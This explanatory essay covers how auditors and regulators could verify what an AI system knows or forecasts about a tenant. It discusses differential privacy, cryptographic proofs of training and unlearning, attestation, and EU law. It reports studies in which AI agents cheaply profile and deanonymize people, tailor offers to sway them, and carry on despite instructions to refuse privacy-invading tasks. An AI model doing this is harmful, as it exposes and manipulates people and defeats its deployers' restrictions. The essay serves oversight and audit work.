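Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, uses smoking to explain what it leaves out. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer that knows a certain man smokes then raises his premium. The study has harmed him, but it would have reached the same conclusion if he had not taken part. Differential privacy requires only that the result be almost the same with or without his data, so this harm is not a violation. The exclusion is deliberate, because preventing such conclusions would make it impossible to learn anything useful about smokers.

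Differential privacy doesn't prevent the system from forecasting Ana, just as it doesn't prevent inferences about the smoker. The system can still combine other tenants' data with the facts in her letters, as it could after a perfect deletion. Differential privacy therefore supports only the claim that the model stores little about her.

Brown and colleagues argue that the guarantee is poorly suited to personal text, even for protecting secrets. In their example, Alice tells Bob about her divorce, and Bob tells Charlie. Deleting everything Alice wrote would leave the secret in Bob's messages. In another example, from the emails of the energy company Enron, an employee sent a colleague the social security number of his wife, who had written nothing herself that could be protected.

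Differential privacy also gives weaker protection to information that appears in more people's data, even though information shared among many people can still be secret. For example, more than 300 journalists worked in secret for over a year on the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly intended for the public. They accept that differentially private training is better than ordinary training, and that actual leaks are often smaller than the proved limits.

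Later work has answered part of this criticism. Zhao and colleagues define protection for a secret instead of a record, and extend it to a secret that appears in several documents. The method of Shim and colleagues applies at the moment of disclosure, which is closer to how people keep secrets, because people remember a secret and judge whom to tell. Both approaches need a way to recognize a secret in unfamiliar wording, which Brown and colleagues thought was beyond the methods of 2022. Today's language models are much better at this, but using them gives up the main attraction of differential privacy, which is that its guarantee doesn't depend on anyone's judgment about content.

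### Proving what went into training

Suppose the company announces that it trained its model without Ana's letters. To let others check this, it can first publish a *commitment* to its training data, which is a short code produced by running the data through a hash function. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same code, so the company can't change the data later without anyone noticing. If the company mixes in a random number before hashing, nobody can learn anything about the data from the code.

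A commitment takes little computation even for huge datasets, but it proves only that the data haven't changed. The company could commit to one dataset and train on another. Searching the committed data for Ana's letters can also miss altered copies, because changing a single comma gives a letter a completely different code.

The next step is to prove that the committed data produced the model. In the simplest version, the company saves the weights at regular points during training, and the auditor repeats some of the stretches between them. Repeating ten stretches out of 1,000 takes about one percent of the original computation. This would expose a company that used the wrong data throughout, but if the company added Ana's letters during only one stretch, the auditor would have a one percent chance of checking that stretch. The company also has to show the auditor its data and weights. Because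 computers round numbers slightly differently, the auditor has to accept small discrepancies, which leaves some room for cheating.

A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids revealing the data and weights. It convinces others that a statement is true without telling them anything else. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, use one to prove that a company has retrained a model without certain data:

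1. The company commits to the training data.
2. It gives every item a hidden bit, 1 to keep it or 0 to remove it, and commits to the bits. Ana checks and signs the commitment for her letters.
3. It retrains the model from scratch, multiplying each item by its bit, so that an item with a 0 has no effect.
4. It commits to the new model and publishes a proof that this model came from the committed data and bits.

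If Ana later asks for more deletions, the method combines the new bits with the old ones so that a 0 can never turn back into a 1.

A dishonest company could still look for other data that have nearly the same effect on the weights as Ana's letters, the weakness that Thudi and colleagues identified. Wang and colleagues make this harder by having a verifiable random process, rather than the company, choose the training batches. If one of 1,024 records is deleted and each batch holds ten, a company that chooses freely has about 3 × 10²³ possible batches to search. With the random process, it has only 103 in each pass through the data.

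This doesn't help if the remaining data contain a near-copy of the deleted item, such as a neighbor's email that quotes Ana's letter. The method can detect near-copies, but Wang and colleagues leave open what to do about them. Deleting the email might violate the neighbor's rights, and people could abuse a rule requiring such deletions to remove other people's data.

These proofs require very little trust in the company. The auditor has to trust the cryptography and, in this version, a one-time setup that generates secret numbers. Someone must destroy those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. The obstacle is scaling the proofs to large models. The largest model Wang and colleagues tested was a neural network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs. Proving a single training step on 50 examples took 0.94 seconds on an ordinary computer, and checking the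 proof took 0.2 seconds. The time to produce a proof grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a million steps would take about 11 days, even for this network with a few dozen weights. Other methods may be faster, but these results are very far from making proofs practical for a model with billions of weights.

### Attestation by secure hardware

A proof of training also can't show which model the landlord uses. For that, the auditor needs evidence from the machine that writes the offers. OpenMined, an organization that develops privacy software, explains the basic tool in OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*. A *secure enclave* is a chip with a secret key that the manufacturer builds in and nobody else knows. The chip can also compute a hash of the software it is running. Together, these make *attestation* possible:

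1. The company gives the auditor the program and weights that it promises to use, and the auditor computes their hash.
2. The chip computes the hash of what it is actually running and signs it with its key.
3. The auditor checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the two hashes match.
4. The landlord's system encrypts its data so that only this chip can read them.

The chip signs a short code regardless of the program's size, so attestation can cover much larger models than zero-knowledge proofs can at present. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has found a way to extract the key. The auditor also has to check every machine involved, because a valid signature from one chip doesn't rule out a second computer that forecasts Ana and sends the result to the first.

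Attestation with a signed log of inputs could support a useful part of the company's promise. The auditor could confirm that a specific program with specific weights wrote Ana's offer, and that it received her payment record but not her letters. This would rule out a forecast based on the letters, but the model could still have inferred one from her payment record, her address and what it had learned about other tenants.

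### Proofs of ignorance and erasure

Commitments, proofs of training and attestation can all establish which data and program the company used, but not what the model inferred. A proof that the company doesn't know what Ana will do would address the concern more directly, and cryptographers do study *proofs of ignorance*. The basic idea is to produce a puzzle without giving anyone the solution. Suppose a fixed public rule turns tomorrow's lottery numbers into a puzzle that all the world's computers couldn't solve in a century. Anyone who checks the rule can conclude that nobody knows the solution, including the person who applied it.

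This works because the puzzle is hard. Ana's decision is easier to predict, since even a coin toss is right about a yes-or-no choice half the time, and a few facts from her letters improve on that. No method of this kind can prove that a learned model lacks information it could compute so easily. The method might work for the letters themselves. If Ana encrypts them with a key that only she has, the company can't read that copy, for the same reason that nobody can solve the puzzle. That would be evidence about the company's access to her words, but not about whether its model can predict her choices.

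A *proof of secure erasure* shows that a device has overwritten its memory. The auditor sends enough random data to fill the memory, then asks for the data back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns all of it had no room to keep anything else. The auditor must know how much memory the device has and make sure the device can't store data elsewhere or get help from another machine.

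These conditions are realistic for a small sensor. At an AI company, the test could show that one server no longer holds a certain model or a spreadsheet of forecasts. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which a fast connection could transfer in minutes. But the test can't detect copies on other servers. It also erases everything, so it can't show that a working model has lost only what it learned from Ana.

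The tenants' association could avoid much of this difficulty by asking for a simpler program. Suppose a ten-line rule sets every rent increase at four percent, minus half a point for tenants who have paid on time for a year. The auditor can read the rule and see that Ana's letters are not among its inputs, so they cannot affect the result. Attestation can then show that this rule set her rent. A language model might still word the accompanying message to make her as likely as possible to sign, so the association should also ask for a standard message.

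## What deployed systems show and what regulators accept

Few landlords will choose a ten-line rule if they can have an assistant that searches the web, reads their files and remembers earlier conversations. Such an assistant can look Ana up. Several recent studies measured how much such systems can find out about people, including people their weights contain almost no information about.

### Profiles of people a model does not know

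Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, gave AI systems the names and main affiliations of 30 consenting computer scientists and checked every fact the systems returned by hand.

| System | Facts per person | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Five language models without web search | 3 to 8 | 0 to 7% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 8 | 71% |
| Specialized agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% |
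| Human experts | 15 | 100% |

Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct about 7 percent of the time, and the other four models were never correct. Some of them usually refused to answer, but DeepSeek V3 never refused and got every fact wrong. An audit of these models' weights would therefore have found very little about the 30 scientists. The agent took about 21 minutes and less than $3 per person to build its profiles, while the human experts took about 18 minutes and found far fewer facts.

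Computer scientists have an unusually large presence online, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations, who checked the facts the agent found about them. The agent, now using GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, with 92 percent accuracy. It worked out one participant's weekly travel routine, family home location and approximate wealth, though no single source stated any of these.

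These are facts, but Ana is worried about forecasts. Another experiment comes closer to testing those. Volunteers chose between job offers, products and article titles without knowing that the agent had used its profile of them to shape half of the options. Those options received 87 to 90 percent of the votes when the alternatives used no information about the person. This doesn't show that the agent made a forecast specific to each person, because knowing only a volunteer's age and occupation might have worked nearly as well. But it suggests that an easily built profile is enough to make an offer more attractive to its target.

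Chen and colleagues also instructed four models to refuse tasks that invade people's privacy. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, the instruction blocked nothing, and in the other it blocked 7 percent of attempts. If Ana's company cites a similar instruction as evidence that its system does not profile tenants, the auditor should give it little weight.

A system may not need Ana's name either. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent with web search to work out who each user was. It identified 226 (67 percent) and named the wrong person 25 times. In most of the remaining cases, it gave no answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

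Lermen and colleagues compared their method with older ones by matching forum accounts to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles. With the threshold set so that 99 percent of the proposed matches were right, their method found 45.1 percent of the true matches, while a method adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous film ratings found 0.1 percent.

People who link their accounts publicly are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most anonymous accounts would be harder to identify. They also tested the agent on 33 partly redacted interviews with scientists. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of those answers correct, although they could not fully verify them. Still, if Ana has written anonymously on a tenants' forum that she could never face moving again, she can't be sure her landlord's assistant won't connect the post with her.

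### Traits revealed by advertisements

A system can also learn about someone from material they didn't write. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to infer six traits of each of 891 Australian volunteers using only the advertisements Facebook had shown them, 435,314 in total. They compared its accuracy with two ways of guessing from national statistics.

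| Trait | Gemini, from advertisements | Random guess in national proportions | Most common answer nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 76.4% | 49.9% | 36.5% |
| Employment | 62.5% | 46.9% | 56.7% |
| Education | 44.4% | 26.6% | 21.8% |
| Party preference | 41.6% | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Age bracket | 40.8% | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Income bracket | 9.0% | 8.3% | 9.3% |

The advertisements revealed nothing useful about exact income brackets, and the lead on gender is smaller than it looks. The nationally more common gender made up only 36.5 percent of the volunteers, so someone who always guessed the other one would have been right 63.5 percent of the time. The advertisements therefore improved on that guess by about 13 points, not 26. However, the researchers estimated that the method cost only 1/223 of what human analysts would charge for the same work.

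All six traits are group facts, so inferring them improves a system's group baseline for Ana without yet producing a forecast specific to her. But Facebook chooses advertisements partly by predicting what each user will respond to. Anyone who sees Ana's advertisements therefore gets some of Facebook's predictions about her, and an audit of the landlord's system would find no trace of the model that made them.

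### Auditing memory, tools and logs

An audit of the weights can't rule out that an AI system has modeled or forecast particular people. The auditor also has to examine what the system has stored, what it can look up and what it has done.

Memory is the easiest of these to inspect. In October 2025, Germany's data protection authorities published guidance on systems that retrieve documents before they answer. According to *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, the annual report of Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI), the guidance notes that such systems keep personal data in documents and a searchable database, where the company can correct or delete the data. The company can also record which documents each answer relied on, but none of these steps removes anything from the language model itself.

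The auditor should search for summaries as well as original documents. Chen, Zhang and colleagues studied recent leaks and found that AI search services often kept profiles of people, including phone numbers, after the original posts were gone. Deleting Ana's letters from the landlord's files does not help her if the assistant's memory still holds a note that she is "unlikely to move".

Tools are harder, because the web is too large to inspect and changes every day. The auditor can list the tools the system may use, but only a log can show which ones it used for Ana's offer. To be useful, the log would have to record:

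1. **Inputs.** The complete text that the model received at each step, including hidden instructions and pasted files.
2. **Tool use.** Every search, database query and request to another model or a tenant-scoring firm, together with the results, since the same search may return something else next month.
3. **Memory.** Every note that the system read or wrote, with the date.
4. **Version.** The exact model, its settings and its random choices, so that the auditor can rerun the request.
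5. **Outputs.** Every draft and intermediate answer, the final offer, and the people or programs that received them.

If this log contains a web search for Ana's name just before the offer, the company will struggle to claim that the system knew only her payment record. If that record is the only information about her in the log, any forecast of her must have come from the record and the system's weights. Item 4 helps here because it lets the auditor repeat the request with a different name or with a probe attached.

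The log also has to be complete. The landlord could use a private phone to ask a second assistant about Ana, then type the result into the first one as a "suggested increase". Attestation can show that the logged program wrote the offer, but not where the landlord got that number.

Such a log would probably be the most detailed file on Ana that anyone holds. The company should encrypt it, let only the auditor read it and delete it after an agreed period. That period must be long enough for her to dispute a rent increase.

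### When a model counts as anonymous

The tenants' association could demand all this in a contract, but European law covers the narrower question of whether a trained model contains personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A model that contains none is legally anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to the model itself.

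In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explained how to check whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model or obtain them through queries, even by accident. Authorities assessing a model must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anybody else, which depend on the cost and time, the available technology, who has access to the model, and what other information could help to identify the person. A model that anyone can download therefore needs stronger evidence of anonymity than one that only a few employees can use.

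The EDPB lists evidence that an authority may consider:

- how the company chose its sources and removed personal data before training
- whether it used protective training methods such as differential privacy
- code reviews and audits showing that it carried out its plans
- tests against known attacks, including membership inference and attempts to make the model repeat its training data, with details of who ran them, when and how
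- risk assessments and the advice of the company's data protection officer

No item on the list is conclusive. The EDPB also warns that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. Ana's auditor had the same difficulty with 3,000 failed prompts. The law addresses this difficulty by putting the burden of proof on the company. If an authority can't confirm that the protective measures were effective, it may conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

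Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) had taken a very different view five months earlier. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model stores no personal data. In its example, a model splits the name Mia Müller into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training only adjusts how likely each fragment is to follow others. According to the commissioner, neither the fragments nor these relationships refer to a particular person. Researchers can sometimes make models repeat training data, but the commissioner did not consider this a reasonable means of identifying anyone, because it takes too much work and may be illegal.

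If this were right, Ana could ask the company to delete her letters from its files and correct false answers about her, but she would have no rights over the model. The argument from fragments is weak, however, because what matters is whether the arrangement of the fragments lets someone recover facts about a person. A phone book stores names as letters of the alphabet, each of which appears in thousands of other names, and it still contains personal data. Tests such as WikiMem show that such facts can often be recovered from a model. The EDPB likewise holds that information can relate to a person even if a model encodes it in a form that hides the connection.

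The commissioner seems to have given up the position that language models never store personal data. The law professor Pesch reports in *AI hot mess* that the commissioner abandoned it during a court hearing in Cologne on 22 May 2025. Pesch relies on two people who were present, one from the plaintiff's side, because the official minutes mention that the commissioner made a statement but not what he said. The commissioner's annual report for 2025 fits this account. It discusses ARGO-CL, a language model that drafts doctors' letters at Hamburg's university hospital. The hospital's subsidiary trained the model on patient files with the names replaced. The report applies the EDPB's opinion and leaves open whether the model is anonymous, a question that would not arise if language models never stored personal data.

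Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), opened a public consultation by stating that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data, both verbatim and in meaning. In *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, two of its staff members, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), deliberately define memorization to include paraphrases. This definition helps Ana, because a system that tells her landlord she "resisted an eviction" has revealed a fact about her even if no training document used those words.

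In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a response to a consultation by Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI), Pesch (2025) argues that a model's made-up statements about real people violate the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. The EDPB's definition of personal data also covers inaccurate data that a model has inferred statistically. A made-up profile that calls a real person restless could therefore be unlawful.

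### What authorities have accepted as evidence

Authorities and courts have often had to rely on what companies tell them. At the Cologne hearing, a consumer protection agency sought to stop Meta from training its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court sided with Meta the next day. According to Pesch, who criticizes the judgment, the court relied heavily on informal statements by a Meta manager and on a one-page press release that the Irish data protection authority had issued the night before. Urgent proceedings allow only a brief review, but the case shows how little technical evidence a court may have when it decides.

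Testing a product independently is difficult even for an authority with its own laboratory. In 2025, the Hamburg commissioner bought two pairs of Meta's AI glasses, had forensic specialists take one pair apart and recorded the data it transmitted. Most of the data was encrypted, which limited what the specialists could learn about its content. Ana's auditor would face the same obstacle if the company refused to provide its server logs.

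Some authorities have ordered companies to delete their models. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app, to destroy face recognition models built with users' photos and to confirm this in a sworn statement. Deleting a whole model avoids the uncertainties of unlearning. The company can be punished if it lies in the statement, but the statement can't show an outsider that no copy survives.

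The European rules may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the AI Act and other laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules*, 2026). *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data but streamline the rules for AI training. Keeping that definition would preserve the basis for the EDPB's test.

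In *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026), the privacy organization noyb, which opposes the change and has challenged Meta's training plans, speaks of "massive loopholes for AI". The article describes the change as already passed, but the member states had only agreed on their position for negotiations with the European Parliament.

### The ban on predicting a person's crimes

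Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

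If the police used the landlord's system to predict how likely Ana is to commit fraud from her age, address, debts and the tone of her letters, that would fall under the ban. If an investigator already has a forged payslip with her signature and uses the system to help assess it, the exception probably applies. The rule therefore depends on what the forecast is based on and what it is for, so a system that is able to make a banned prediction does not necessarily violate the rule.

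An auditor could test the word "solely" by removing the forged payslip from the file and running the request again. If Ana's risk score stays the same, the payslip was probably only there for appearance, and the prediction rests on her profile. If the score drops sharply, the payslip mattered, although her profile may have mattered too.

The Act does not require an experiment like this. National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban by investigating complaints and suspicions, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Police tools that predict offending partly from other evidence fall outside the ban but count as high-risk, so the Act requires them to have technical documentation and automatic logs, which an inspector could check.

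Who does the checking is also in dispute. In his report for 2025, the Hamburg commissioner argues that the Act gives data protection authorities supervision of high-risk systems used by the police. The German government's draft law would have given it to the Federal Network Agency, which mainly regulates energy and telecommunications.

### How the legal standard differs from Ana's question

The EDPB's test asks whether anyone is reasonably likely to get personal data out of a model. Ana asks whether the system has forecast what she will do, or could. The answers can differ in both directions:

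| Situation | EDPB's anonymity test | Ana's question |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives her date of birth to anyone who asks but predicts her choices no better than the group baseline | Fails | No person-specific forecast |
| The model learned nothing about her, but the landlord pastes in her letters | Passes as far as she is concerned | The system can forecast her |
| The model learned from her letters, but only an extremely expensive attack could extract them | May pass | The system may use what it learned in her offer |

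The test's focus on extraction explains the last row. An outsider might need millions of dollars to recover a sentence from Ana's letters, while the system can draw on what it learned from them at no extra cost whenever it writes to her.

The legal standard also changes with technology, so a company that met it in 2024 might fail it today with the same model. In 2024, the Hamburg commissioner could dismiss extraction as an effort that only researchers would make. Identifying people has since become very cheap, at $1 to $4 per attempt in the study by Lermen and colleagues. They searched the web and did not extract anything from weights, but the EDPB counts other available information among the means of identification. If a model outputs "a nurse who fought her eviction after the flood", and an agent can attach a name to that description for a few dollars, the statement is much harder to call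 anonymous.

Other parts of the GDPR come closer to what Ana wants to know. Even if the model is anonymous, the law applies to the letters the landlord pastes into it. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing, including profiling, and that significantly affect a person. The company must then give meaningful information about the logic involved. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a firm that sells landlords a prediction of Ana's behavior might not escape the rule by letting the landlord make the final decision. The EDPB mentions Article 22 in its opinion but does not analyze it, so its guidance on evidence covers what a model stores, not how to prove that a forecast went unused.
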